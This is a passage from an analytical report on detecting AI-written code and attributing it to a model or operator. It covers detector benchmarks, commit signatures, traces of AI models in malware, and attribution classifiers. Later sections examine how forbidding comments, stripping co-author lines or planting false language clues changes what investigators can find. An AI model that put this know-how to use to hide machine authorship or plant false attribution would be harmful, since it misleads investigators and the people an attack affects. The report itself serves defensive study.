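Even so, detectors don't always do much worse on languages they weren't trained on. Ispas and Nisioi's version of CodeBERT misclassified 20% of JavaScript samples and 19% of C samples, compared with 14% for C++ and Java. On a related dataset, Skurla and colleagues' system did comparatively well on C and C#, neither of which was in its training data.

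### A wrong threshold can look like a failed detector

The share of machine-written code may also have changed between training and testing. *Team Duo at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (Subhiksha G, Sanjai M and colleagues, 2026) reports that a CodeBERT classifier had a recall of 88% on unseen languages and domains but a precision of only 22%. If 88% of the machine-written samples made up only 22% of the flagged samples, then at most about a quarter of the test samples were machine-written, compared with 52% of the training data. A detector that flagged about half of the test samples, as its training would suggest, was bound to raise many false alarms.

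A badly placed threshold explains much of the apparent inability of Skurla and colleagues' best model to recognise machine-written code. The model, Gemma 3 with 27 billion parameters, scored 0.480 when they flagged every sample to which it gave a probability above 50% of being machine-written. When they flagged only samples to which it gave a probability of 100%, it scored 0.698 and came tenth.

Ispas and Nisioi balanced the languages in their training data and deleted comments from a random 10% of training samples, so that the classifier would rely less on the comment style of any one language. They also adjusted their thresholds using languages held back from training and a set of difficult samples. With the same kind of model as the organisers' baseline, they scored 0.737, compared with the baseline's 0.305. They did not test these changes separately, so the effect of deleting comments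 is unknown.

A defender can make the same adjustments but has no leaderboard to show whether they helped. To find out, the defender needs a labelled sample of the code the detector will examine.

### New models and mixed authorship

Subtask B tested detectors on a mix of models, some of which were missing from the training data, though other models from the same families were in it. Scores were low. Ispas and Nisioi came seventh with a macro-F1 of 0.422, compared with 0.229 for the organisers' baseline and 0.091 for guessing. They recognised human code well, and most of their mistakes confused one model family with another. The scores cover familiar and new models together, so they don't show how much of the difficulty came from the new ones. The ten families did not include Anthropic's Claude.

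Kupfer, Hader and colleagues (2026), who came fifth in subtask B, also found that comments and other natural language in the samples helped to identify the model family (*WWTC@UniA at SemEval-2026 Task 13*).

In subtask C, Skurla and colleagues scored 0.686 and came fifth. On the related dataset, their system did worst on hybrid code, which it most often confused with purely machine-written code. A detector that outputs only "human" or "machine" cannot label hybrid code correctly.

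The organisers found the same weakness on a larger scale in *AICD Bench* (Orel, Azizov and colleagues, 2026), which tested a range of detectors on two million samples by people and 77 models in nine languages. The detectors' performance was "far below practical usability", especially on unfamiliar kinds of code, hybrids of human and machine code, and code made to look human-written.

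## Naming the model or the operator

Once a detector has flagged a script as machine-written, an investigator may want to identify the model (or the tool that ran it) and the operator. Knowing the model is rarely enough to identify the operator, but the police can use it to work out which company to ask for account records.

Cursor and GitHub Copilot let users choose among models from several companies, so evidence that someone used Cursor doesn't show which model wrote the code.

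| Evidence | On the model or tool | On the operator |
|---|---|---|
| Co-author line in a commit | Names the tool, sometimes the model version | Little, unless it also names a person |
| Marks left over from a chat | May point to one product | How carefully the operator edits |
| Wording and structure of the code | Resemblance to models someone has tested | Little, if many people use that model |
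| Language of the comments | Little | Perhaps the language of the requests |
| Payment addresses, accounts, servers | Little | Often the best lead, if the operator supplied them |

### Signatures on commits

Git, the system most projects use to record their history, lets a commit message end in labelled lines called trailers. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) describes three ways agents sign commits. Most often, the agent adds itself as a co-author in a trailer. Less commonly, it appears as the commit's author, and some agents add a further line such as "Generated by: Claude".

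A commit trailer can identify the model. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) collected 7,786,771 commits with Claude Code's co-author line, which includes a model identifier such as `claude-opus-4`. Commits by GitHub's Copilot coding agent also help identify the operator. According to GitHub's *Trace any Copilot coding agent commit to its session logs* (2026), they list Copilot as the author and the person who assigned the task as co-author, and they link to the session logs. A company that monitors its own agents can follow that link instead of guessing from style.

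Git doesn't check whether a co-author line is true, and anyone can add, change or delete one. Deleted lines usually leave no trace in the finished history, so it can't be used to measure how often people remove them. The best evidence comes from projects where researchers know from another source that an agent did the work. In *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026), language model sessions made all 2,778 commits in a mathematics project. Only 788 of them (28.4%) named an agent as author or co-author. The other 1,990 looked like human work, partly because early sessions committed under the accounts of the people whose machines they ran on.

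*Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) found 21,078 projects that contained Claude configuration files. In 63.6% of them, at least one commit showed signs of Claude. The remaining projects may have used Claude without a signature, or set it up and never used it for a commit.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) notes that OpenAI Codex does not sign its commits. Khosravani and Mockus found 843 Codex commits in their October 2025 data, compared with 850,157 by Claude Code, although Codex had the most pull requests of any agent. Signature counts therefore depend more on whether a tool signs its commits than on how much people use it.

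A missing signature isn't a sign of concealment either, since some projects forbid AI signatures. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (Zarzycki, 2026) studied the instruction files that popular projects write for agents. Among projects with rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited crediting an AI, and only 59 projects required it. Rules on pull requests more often required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%). *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) reports that the Python project `requests` lets contributors use LLMs but tells them to remove any LLM co-author tags.

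Disclosure also depends on personal habit. In one scientific project that *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026) examined, half of the commits made in 2026 disclosed AI use, but a single maintainer had made 1,107 of those 1,145 commits.

Software defaults can also change what a signature means. In April 2026, a developer changed the default in Microsoft's editor VS Code so that it credited Copilot on every commit involving AI interaction. The news site It's FOSS reports that this included autocompletion and that Microsoft gave users no notice. Horikawa and colleagues note that the default changed in three consecutive releases. A Copilot co-author line from that period may mean that an agent wrote the whole change, or that a person accepted one suggested word.

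### Marks left in malware

Malware authors have little reason to identify themselves, but some leave traces of an AI model in their code. Arctic Wolf searched several malware collections and found 22,331 files from February 2025 to February 2026 that matched its rules for AI involvement. It wrote the rules in YARA, a language for describing text or byte patterns to look for in files.

Two rules that looked for emoji in code produced 39% of the matches, and a rule for scripts with more comments than code produced another 5%. Rules for programs that call an LLM as they run, or that contain an access key for one, produced 15%. A match on those last rules shows that a program uses a model, but a person could still have written the program.

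Arctic Wolf gives no false positive rate and doesn't report testing the rules on code known to be written by people. People also put emoji in scripts, so the study can't show how many of the 22,331 files a model wrote. Of these files, 39% had not been flagged by any signature-based antivirus program. Arctic Wolf takes this as a sign that much of the malware is new in structure, but some of the unflagged files could be harmless and have matched a rule by chance.

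Two kinds of mark pointed to DeepSeek, a Chinese company's model. One was a file name beginning with `deepseek_`, which suggests that the operator saved the model's output and never renamed it. The other was a set of source references that Arctic Wolf found inside malware code. DeepSeek's web-search mode inserts these references into its answers as the word "citation" and a number in square brackets. They are better evidence than the file name because they come from a feature of one product and a person would have little reason to type them.

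Arctic Wolf reviewed 92 scripts by hand, and more than half had DeepSeek file names. It favoured scripts with distinctive marks when choosing them, so the share among all the files was probably lower. Arctic Wolf also links a surge in malware to the release of DeepSeek's R1 model on 20 January 2025. Monthly submissions rose from 155 in February to 1,441 in March, but the data begin after the release, so there is no earlier level for comparison.

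Arctic Wolf also grouped the samples by the human language in their comments, names and messages, and rated its confidence in each group:

| Language | Typical malware | Typical use of AI | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | Control panels for rent, ransomware, remote-access tools | Planning the overall structure, with requests in Russian | High |
| English | Data stealers, some working and some broken | Supplying a frame, sometimes for features that cannot work | Medium |
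| Portuguese | Partly working data stealers | Wishful requests, many emoji | High |
| Turkish | Tools for testing antivirus evasion | Writing one module at a time | High |
| Indonesian | Tools for attacking websites | Building frameworks of several modules | High |
| Chinese | Tools for attacking cloud systems | Planning notes in the comments | Medium |

These groups are useful for sorting samples, but each could contain many unrelated operators. Arctic Wolf tied only about 1.4% of the files (roughly 310) to threat groups it already tracked, including state-backed ones. It concluded that unknown or less skilled attackers made the overwhelming majority.

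That conclusion doesn't follow for AI-written malware in general. A search for leftover marks finds only the files that still have them, so it can't show how much AI-written malware has none. If skilled groups clean up their code more carefully, a collection built from such a search will include few of them.

### Training a classifier to name the model

When a file has no obvious marks, an investigator can try statistical attribution, which compares the code with samples from known models. Bisztray and colleagues built a large test of this for the language C. They wrote 300 task templates with blanks to fill in, such as sorting a list of a given length, and turned them into 4,000 tasks. Eight models answered each task:

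- GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini
- Claude 3.5 Haiku
- Gemini 2.5 Flash
- DeepSeek-V3
- Llama 3.3
- Qwen2.5.

The researchers removed exact duplicates and programs that wouldn't compile, which left 32,000 programs, the same number for each model. They trained classifiers on 80% of the programs and tested them on the rest.

Their own classifier started from CodeT5+, a model with 770 million parameters. CodeT5+ has an encoder, which turns code into lists of numbers, and a decoder, which writes new text. Naming an author doesn't require new text, so they removed the decoder. The remaining part works as follows:

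1. The encoder reads the first 512 tokens of the program through 24 layers.
2. The classifier takes the list of numbers at the position of the first token, which can reflect everything the encoder has read.
3. Two further layers turn that list into a probability for each candidate model. During training, a random 20% of the values between these layers are switched off, so that the classifier doesn't depend too much on any one of them.
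4. The candidate with the highest probability is the answer.

The neural classifier told GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 apart 97.56% of the time, although they should have been the hardest pair to separate because they come from the same company. With five candidates from different companies, it was right 95.40% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. XGBoost, a conventional method that combines many small decision trees, reached 90.80% with hand-picked features. It trained in under a minute, while the neural classifier took about three hours.

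Comments were the strongest single cue. Asked to print one line of text, GPT-4o explained in a comment that the program would print a message, and GPT-4.1 wrote no comments at all. Bisztray and colleagues removed the comments and retrained several of the classifiers:

| Classifier | Candidates | With comments | Without comments |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BERT | 2 | 94.75% | 91.62% |
| XGBoost | 2 | 92.2% | 89.7% |
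| BERT | 5 | 92.65% | 85.45% |

No measure of the code's structure changed the conventional classifiers' accuracy on the two-model task by more than about 0.4 percentage points. The five-model result suggests that comments matter more when there are more candidates. They aren't essential, since BERT, an older neural model that reads text, still named the right one of five models 85% of the time without them. The researchers don't report a result without comments for their best classifier.

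Each template appeared about 13 times, so the same kinds of task probably occurred in both training and test data. The classifier may have learned each model's usual solutions, as may also have happened in Tihanyi and colleagues' JavaScript experiments, which included minified code. Bisztray and colleagues also tested their classifier on programs for new tasks. They report that it identified both OpenAI models correctly with at least 99% confidence, but they don't say how many programs they tested.

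The approach also works in languages other than C. *Code Fingerprints* (2026) reports reliable attribution among four models in four programming languages, using a method that separates what a program does from how each model writes it.

### Fingerprints of coding agents

Code in real projects is harder to attribute, because an agent often edits existing files and follows their conventions. In *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, Ghaleb (2026) trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests by five agents. The classifier used 41 features of the commit messages, descriptions and code, and had an average F1 of 97.2%.

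Codex wrote 65% of the pull requests, so the average mostly reflects how well the classifier recognised Codex. Claude Code wrote only 458, and the classifier identified 57% of them correctly. It attributed 137 of the others to Devin.

The study concluded that Codex stood out for its multi-line commit messages. Later that year, *AgenTag* (Ghaleb, 2026) found instead that Codex wrote the shortest messages, with a median of 35 characters. The earlier measure had shown that message format helped to identify Codex, but not whether Codex used multi-line messages more or less often than other agents. Trailers such as co-author lines had also distorted the feature by making one-line messages look longer. When Ghaleb removed them, the share of Devin's messages that ran over several lines fell from about 84% to 28%.

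For *AgenTag*, Ghaleb removed the trailers, tool links, standard templates and agents' names before training a new classifier on the text of descriptions and commit messages. The table gives F1 scores:

| Agent | With markers | Without markers |
|---|---:|---:|
| OpenAI Codex | 0.992 | 0.983 |
| GitHub Copilot | 0.985 | 0.971 |
| Devin | 0.945 | 0.878 |
| Cursor | 0.832 | 0.739 |
| Claude Code | 0.717 | 0.446 |

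Removing the markers made almost no difference to how well the classifier identified Codex and Copilot, because other habits still distinguished them. Copilot, for example, opened 97% of its pull requests with a commit called "Initial plan". Identification of Claude Code suffered far more. The dataset had used the co-author line to label Claude Code's pull requests, so a classifier given that line was partly relying on the same text that determined the label.

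The code itself contributed little. On a balanced sample, descriptions and commit messages gave an F1 of 0.890, while the added code gave 0.589. Ghaleb tried four ways of representing the code, and none did better.

The two studies set different tasks, so this result does not necessarily contradict the results for C programs. Bisztray and colleagues used complete programs, straight from the model, for the same set of programming tasks. Ghaleb used fragments from thousands of projects, each with its own rules, and several of the agents can run the same models. A script that an attacker leaves on a server falls between these cases because it may be complete but usually comes without the pull request description and commit messages that identified the agents best.

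Fingerprints based on a tool's habits can become less reliable when the tool changes. Horikawa and colleagues trained a detector of agent commits on data from June 2025 and never updated it. Its AUC for Copilot fell from 0.83 in July 2025 to 0.61 in May 2026, then recovered to 0.78 by August. Over part of that period, the share of Copilot messages with an "Initial plan" line also fell, from 26.3% to 8.8%, and then recovered, which may explain the change in AUC.

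### Why a closed list inflates confidence

A classifier trained on a closed list of models always picks one of them, and the probability it reports can make a poor match look certain. Classifiers of this kind usually give each candidate a raw score, s, and turn the scores into probabilities with the softmax formula:

p(i) = e^s(i) ÷ Σ e^s(j)

Here p(i) is the probability for candidate i, and the sum covers every candidate on the list. Suppose three candidates have raw scores of 4, 1 and 0. The formula gives the top candidate a probability of about 94%. If the code resembles none of them and the scores are −2, −5 and −6, the top candidate still gets about 94%, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores. A high probability therefore means that one candidate fits better than the others on the list, even if it fits poorly.

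The published accuracy has the same limitation. Suppose a team uses a five-model classifier with 95.4% accuracy, but 40% of the scripts it examines come from other models or from people. Every name the classifier gives those scripts is wrong. Even if it matches its test accuracy on the other 60%, only about 57% of its answers will be right.

Each new release adds a model that existing classifiers cannot name. All eight models that Bisztray and colleagues used date from 2025 or earlier, so a classifier trained on their collection could not name any newer model. They say they tested only a closed group and leave unseen models to future work. Naming only the model's family is not a reliable alternative, given the low scores for that task in the SemEval competition.

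A detector that chooses only between "agent" and "human" tends to fail differently, by labeling an unfamiliar agent's code as human. When Horikawa and colleagues left Claude Code out of their training data and set the threshold using the other agents, the detector labeled only 0.5% of Claude Code's commits as agent-written.

One remedy is to let the classifier label a pull request as matching none of the agents it was trained on. *AgenTag* places each pull request in a space where work by the same agent lies close together, and treats anything far from every known agent as unfamiliar. Ghaleb trained it on four agents at a time and tested whether it could recognise the fifth as new. The average AUC was 0.837, which Ghaleb considers good enough to send cases for review but not to decide authorship. The system could also add the new agent from ten labelled examples, but its F1 for that agent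 was only 0.551.

*Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (Canonne, Pote and Sarkar, 2025) avoids the list by testing whether a set of samples came from one suspect model, using the probabilities that the model assigns to them. The method distinguished between models such as DeepSeek-Coder and CodeGemma with an AUC of at least 0.9, but it needed about 2,000 samples, far more than even JADEPUFFER's 600 payloads would provide.

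An honest report on a single script would state which candidate the code most resembles, list the other candidates and give the date of the training data. The team should also leave one model at a time out of the training data and measure how confidently the classifier attributes that model's code to another model.

### When operators share a model

Before LLMs, the same comment style in two attacks could suggest that one person was behind both. Arctic Wolf argues that shared models weaken this evidence, because the same marks appear whether the operator is a state-backed group or an ordinary criminal. Two strangers who ask one model for a script that lists large files might both get a variable called `limit_bytes` and the message "Large file found:". An operator who changes models can also look like two people. Arctic Wolf bases its argument on the samples it examined and doesn't measure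 how much accuracy investigators lose.

The language of an operator's requests may still help tell some operators apart, because models usually answer in the language of the request and often write comments in it too. But this only narrows the search to people who speak that language, and an operator can ask for comments in any language. A model may also tend to use a particular language regardless of the request, so the Chinese planning comment in the marimo intrusion does not establish the operator's nationality.

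An operator's working habits can narrow the search a little further. Some operators build a tool one module at a time, and others keep the file names the model suggested or forget to delete its disclaimers. These habits come from how a person uses the model, so they may persist when the person switches models. They are also common among beginners, so a match is stronger evidence when it involves several unusual habits.

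The strongest links in Arctic Wolf's study come from details that a model wouldn't generate independently for two different people. Its analysts followed NyxStealer, a program that steals browser passwords, through six generations. The samples shared a codebase and a working folder called `nyx-local`, and they sent stolen data to Discord, a chat service, through addresses tied to particular channels. An investigator can ask Discord who created those channels. But NyxStealer's makers sell it as a service, so evidence about its developer may not identify the customer who used it in a given attack.

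### A planted identity

Attackers were planting false clues to their identity well before LLMs. In February 2018, malware called Olympic Destroyer disrupted computer systems during the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea. It contained a false clue pointing to Lazarus, a hacking group with ties to North Korea. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a small block of data, called the Rich header, that records the versions of those tools. The header in Olympic Destroyer exactly matched one from Lazarus malware.

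Researchers at the security company Kaspersky compared the header with the rest of the program and found that the header listed tools from the 1990s, but the code had been built with a much later version. Someone had copied the header from Lazarus malware to mislead investigators. In October 2020, US prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a series of attacks that included this one.

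Forging that header took technical knowledge, but an operator can plant a foreign-language comment or a model's name just by asking for it. Kaspersky exposed the forgery by checking the header against something the attackers had failed to change. Investigators can similarly compare the identity a comment suggests with the servers, accounts and payments behind the attack.

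## When the model is told not to comment

An operator who wants code without comments can delete them afterwards or instruct the model not to write them. Deleting comments leaves the rest of the program unchanged, but an instruction applies while the model is writing, so it can also change the program's names, structure and length.

Suppose the operator who wanted a list of large files had added "no comments, keep it short" to the request. The model might have written:

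```python
from pathlib import Path

for p in Path("reports").rglob("*"):
    if p.stat().st_size > 50_000_000:
        print(p)
```

This version omits the original script's docstring and comment, as well as the names `find_large_files` and `limit_bytes` and the message "Large file found:". Deleting only the docstring and comment would have left the names and message in place, and another model might have kept them.

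An investigator may be able to recover deleted comments from a session log or an earlier commit, but there are none to recover if the model never wrote any.

Most of the models that researchers have tested comment their code by default but largely stop when given a one-line instruction not to. Some keep commenting anyway, and even a model that usually follows the instruction may include a comment occasionally when it writes hundreds of scripts.

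### Fourteen models told to stop

The most direct evidence comes from Pan and colleagues, whose experiments with borrowed comments showed how strongly a model's code can depend on the comments above it. They also gave 14 models the 1,055 LiveCodeBench programming problems under ten sets of instructions. In one set, they told the models to output only the final code, without inline comments, block comments, docstrings or "any explanatory text".

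On average, comments fell from 22.7% to 6.3% of the tokens in a program. The table shows eight of the models and the average for all 14.

| Model | Comment share by default | Comment share when forbidden | Problems solved by default | Problems solved when forbidden |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 39.5% | 0.1% | 72.5% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 22.6% | 0.1% | 64.3% | 58.2% |
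| Mistral Small | 16.9% | 0.3% | 44.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex Mini | 0.6% | 0.1% | 64.6% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 58.6% | 7.3% | 53.7% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 39.4% | 9.4% | 59.6% | 46.1% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 36.3% | 24.6% | 55.9% | 56.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 37.7% | 26.6% | 59.8% | 58.3% |
| All 14 | 22.7% | 6.3% | 54.8% | 51.6% |

Twelve of the 14 models got below 10%. The exceptions, MiMo-V2-Flash and Qwen3-235B, kept about two thirds of their usual commenting. A milder instruction, which allowed one short comment per block of code, lowered the average only to 14.9%. Two models that had commented little by default, Llama 4 Maverick and CodeGeeX4, commented slightly more under this instruction.

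These percentages are average shares of the text, not the share of programs that complied. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.1% could mean that about 1 program in 400 had its usual amount of commenting and the rest had none, or that 1 program in 20 had a single comment of about five tokens. The second pattern would give a monitoring team many more chances to find a comment, but the averages don't show which pattern occurred.

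When told not to comment, 11 of the 14 models also wrote shorter code, by a rough estimate. The estimate is each model's average program length multiplied by the share that was not comments. For DeepSeek-V3.2, it fell from about 467 tokens to 269.

Four models solved significantly fewer problems when they could not comment: Gemma 4 E4B, GPT-5.4 Nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.2. The three models with the largest drops normally write a long block of comments before the code, and Pan and colleagues think they rely on that block to work out the solution. Deleting comments afterwards doesn't lower the number of problems solved, because the program is already finished.

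This qualifies the finding in *Show and Tell* that more than 97% of programs still worked when a model had to be brief. An operator whose model comments heavily can lose performance by telling it not to comment. But contest problems are harder than most of the commands in an intrusion, and none of the 14 models is among the strongest of late 2026, so the loss in practice may be small.

### What the instruction did to a detector

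Pan and colleagues measured comments and correctness but did not run a detector on the code. In an older experiment, *Assessing AI Detectors in Identifying AI-Generated Code*, Pan, Shin and colleagues (2024) did so on Python code written by ChatGPT. They collected 5,069 programming problems with human solutions and had ChatGPT solve the problems using 13 variants of the prompt, one of which told it to leave out comments. They don't report how often ChatGPT left them out.

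One of the five detectors, GLTR, rates text by how predictable each word is to an older language model. It recognised 36% of ChatGPT's ordinary solutions as machine-written. Its detection rate was 18 to 53 percentage points higher on five variants, including solutions without comments, solutions with added tests and solutions with useless code.

Telling a model not to comment can therefore make its code easier to detect, as deleting comments did for some of Rahman and colleagues' classifiers. One possible reason is that code follows stricter rules than English, so removing the English made the average word more predictable. GLTR wrongly flagged about 35% of the human solutions, which were the same in every variant, so it would have been a poor tool even at its best. Two of the other detectors, GPTZero and one built for GPT-2, labelled nearly all the code human, with or without comments.

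This result is now mainly of historical interest, because the detectors were designed for prose and the code came from a model several generations old. The direction of the change still shows that forbidding comments does not necessarily protect an operator from detectors.

### Rules that have to last a whole session

Contest problems test one short request at a time. An agent's operator would more likely put the rule against comments in a system prompt (standing instructions the model receives before any request) or a project's instruction file, and expect it to apply for hours.

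Benchmarks suggest that models often fail to follow style rules, although the figures here cover many kinds of rule and none is for comments alone. In *A Hierarchical and Evolvable Benchmark for Fine-Grained Code Instruction Following* (2025), models met 51.8% of the constraints on coding style. *CIFE* (Gunnu, Guttula and Patel, 2025) tested 14 models on 1,000 Python tasks with an average of seven constraints each. Strong models scored above 90% on a partial measure of adherence but only 39% to 66% on a strict one. Small failure rates add up to gaps like this, since a model that meets each of seven constraints 90% of the time, independently, will meet all seven only 48% of the time.

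*Harness-IF* (2026) tested 12 frontier models on 256 rules in multi-turn coding tasks, and every model did worse on rules that went against its usual behaviour. "Write no comments" is such a rule for a model that normally comments heavily. OpenAI Codex would barely have to change to follow it, since its median pull request in Kraishan's data already had no comments. Models also gave more weight to rules in system prompts, project files and the user's own instructions than to rules in descriptions of tools and skills.

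In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) studied real projects instead of test tasks. They extracted rules from projects' instruction files, had a model write a small checking program for each rule, and ran the programs on agents' commits. They could check 2,053 rules this way. On average, agents followed a rule in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied.

Few individual rules were near that average. Agents followed 54.4% of the rules every time, 37.3% never, and only 8.3% some of the time. This is partly due to small samples, since a rule with one relevant commit can only score 0% or 100%. But among rules with at least five relevant commits, 86% still scored 0% or 100%.

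The individual figures are rough, because only 71% of the 94 checking programs that Voria and colleagues reviewed by hand tested what the rule required. Rules about documentation averaged 60.2%, but the study doesn't separate comments inside code from other documentation.

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) is closer to the subject, though it tested a rule to add a comment. McMillan ran 1,650 Claude Code sessions, and in most of them a project file told the agent to begin every function it wrote or changed with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the rule, the agent never wrote this comment in 1,669 functions, so every appearance was a response to the instruction.

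Claude Sonnet 4.6's compliance ranged from 45% of functions when it reorganised an existing sidebar to 84% when it built a button. The length of the file and the position of the rule within it made no detectable difference.

Compliance also tended to fall as a session went on. Each further function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6% on average. At that rate, an agent that starts at 80% compliance would fall to about 69% after ten functions. The decline was uneven. One of the three longer tasks showed no steady decline, while in another, compliance in one kind of file fell from 98% among the first three functions to 14% late in the session. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data, so it needs a separate test.

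If instructions not to comment fade over a long session the way instructions to add comments do, the agent would start writing comments again, and the later parts of the session would be the best place to look for them. This is an extrapolation, because leaving something out may be easier to keep up than adding an unusual marker.

In some sessions, McMillan also put a contrary rule in a second file, telling the agent not to put comments inside functions. The agent still added the marker to 64.1% of functions, compared with 63.7% without the rule. A general ban on comments may therefore fail when another instruction asks for a specific comment.

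### A habit that outlasted its ban

ChatGPT's em dashes are the best-known case of a stylistic habit that persisted despite instructions. Many readers came to treat the dash as a sign of AI writing, and ChatGPT kept using it even when users told it not to. On 14 November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that if users forbid em dashes in their custom instructions, ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do!" His post is quoted in Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters*. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen* confirms that ChatGPT had previously ignored the instruction.

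OpenAI made a more modest claim, writing that ChatGPT was now "better at" not using em dashes, according to heise online's *Sam Altman*. Digital Trends adds that the change worked through the custom instructions setting and that the same request in an ordinary message might still fail.

*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how often different models use em dashes. Each model wrote ten essays of about 1,000 words, first freely, then with a ban on formatting such as headings and bullet points, and then with an explicit ban on em dashes as well. The table gives em dashes per 1,000 words for the four models that were given all three versions of the task.

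| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| Formatting banned | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Em dashes banned too | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Even when explicitly told not to use em dashes, GPT-4.1 used more than the human average of 3.23 in eight published essays. Its rate under the ban rose to 6.97 in 5,000-word essays. The newer GPT-5.4 used few without the ban and none with it.

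So whether a habit survives an instruction depends on the model. A later version can lose the habit, but it persists where people still use older models. Freeburg ran these tests in February and March 2026, months after Altman's announcement, and GPT-4.1 still broke the rule. This doesn't contradict Altman, because the tests used OpenAI's programming interface, not ChatGPT's custom instructions.

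A ban on comments is clearer than a ban on em dashes, because a model can follow it by leaving out whole lines, while an em dash is a single punctuation mark in prose. The em dash case shows that a habit can persist under a ban, but not how often comments do.

### When a vendor changes the default

The amount of commenting can also change without any instruction from the operator. Pan and colleagues compared how 88 models write code by default, using submissions to LiveCodeBench's public leaderboard for most of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's comment share fell from 71.4% in the March 2025 version to 53.6% in the early May version and 50.4% in the early June version. The share rose for other models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 7.7% in June 2024 to 20.3% in October, and GPT-4o, from 12.3% in May 2024 to 21.5% in August.

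Suppose a team had written a rule in March 2025, like one of Arctic Wolf's, that flagged scripts with more comments than code. The average Gemini 2.5 Pro program would have matched easily. By June it would have been borderline, even though no operator had tried to hide anything. A model update affects everyone who uses the model, so a sudden drop in comments across many unrelated scripts is more likely to come from a vendor's update than from many operators deciding to forbid comments.

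Some settings also affect how much a model comments. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote 28% to 30% comments at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works on a problem before answering. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 24.6% comments normally and 15.9% in its "thinking" mode. Qwen3-235B wrote 13.5% comments in a leaderboard submission and 37.7% when Pan and colleagues ran it themselves. The two runs probably used different settings, since the leaderboard run solved 80.4% of the problems and the other 59.8%.

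The company that makes a coding tool can have the same effect as the company that makes the model, because coding tools usually send their own standing instructions along with the user's request. A sentence about comments in those instructions would apply to every user who hadn't overridden it. A script without comments is therefore poor evidence that its operator told the model not to write them.

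### The arithmetic of slips

A suppression instruction that works almost every time can still fail once in a long operation. Suppose a share p of a model's outputs complies, and an operation consists of n outputs. If the outputs are independent, the chance that all of them comply is p multiplied by itself n times, so:

chance of at least one slip = 1 − p^n

| Share that complies | 10 outputs | 100 outputs | 600 outputs |
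|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.6% | 63% | 99.8% |
| 0.999 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 45% |
| 0.9999 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 5.8% |

The last column's 600 outputs are roughly the number in the JADEPUFFER attack. To keep the chance of any slip across them below 5%, the model would have to comply about 99.991% of the time, or slip less than once in 11,000 outputs.

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gives a rough idea of where a real model might fall. If its 0.1% comment share came from normal commenting in 1 program out of 400, p is about 0.9975 and the chance of at least one slip in 600 programs is about 78%. If the slips were shorter and more frequent, the chance would be higher.

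But a slip is useful only if the comment is informative, and one such as "convert to bytes" would suggest little about purpose. If one slip in ten gave a reason for an action, a model with p = 0.99 would have a 45% chance of giving at least one reason in 600 outputs, compared with a 99.8% chance of leaving at least one comment of any kind. The defender also has to capture and read the output containing that reason.

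The formula assumes that every output has the same chance of complying and that one output's result says nothing about the next. Neither is likely to be quite true, for several reasons:

- Compliance can depend on the session. Imagine that 99% of sessions obey the rule throughout and 1% ignore it throughout. The average is still 0.99, but a single session of 600 outputs has a 1% chance of containing a slip. The split that Voria and colleagues found, with most rules followed always or never, suggests that this kind of clustering is common.
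- An agent usually has its earlier output in front of it. A long run of scripts without comments may encourage more of the same, and one comment may lead to others.
- The chance may change over time, as it did in McMillan's longer sessions. A compliance rate from short tests would then be too high for the end of a long session.
- Similar requests tend to get similar answers. If an agent sends nearly the same command 50 times, that is closer to one trial than to 50.

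Clustering usually makes an operation with no comments at all more likely than the formula suggests, while a decline in compliance makes it less likely. The table therefore shows how quickly small failure rates add up, but it does not reliably predict what one attacker will leave behind.

JADEPUFFER's comments don't show whether telling a model not to comment works, because the operator's instructions aren't available. The model may have written comments despite a ban, or the operator may never have thought to forbid them.

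### Whether the explanation moves elsewhere

A model told not to write comments could put much of the same information into longer names or printed messages, where a monitoring team could still read it. In the script that lists large files, `limit_mb` might become `size_limit_in_megabytes`, and the program might print "Converting limit to bytes" as it runs.

Pan and colleagues counted only comments and docstrings, so their study doesn't directly test whether explanation moved into names and messages. If much of it had, the rest of the program should have grown, but by the rough estimate above it shrank for 11 of the 14 models. It grew from about 411 tokens to 440 for GPT-5.4 Nano, and very slightly for Qwen3-235B. MiMo-V2-Flash's code grew much more, but Pan and colleagues attribute its longer output to programs where the model failed to stop. Shorter code could still contain longer names,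 so these figures are weak evidence, and only against a large shift.

Freeburg's essays allow a similar comparison in prose. When headings and bullet points were off limits, the em dash rate fell for most of the models that used em dashes at all, although Freeburg's description of the em dash as formatting "leaking into prose" might lead one to expect a rise. The rate rose for two models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, by amounts small enough to be chance.

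Names and messages may also remain because the operator didn't mention them. The instruction that Pan and colleagues used covers comments, docstrings and explanatory text, so a descriptive function name doesn't violate it. This would be fairly easy to test by giving a model the same tasks with and without the instruction, then comparing the length of the names and the number and wording of the printed messages.

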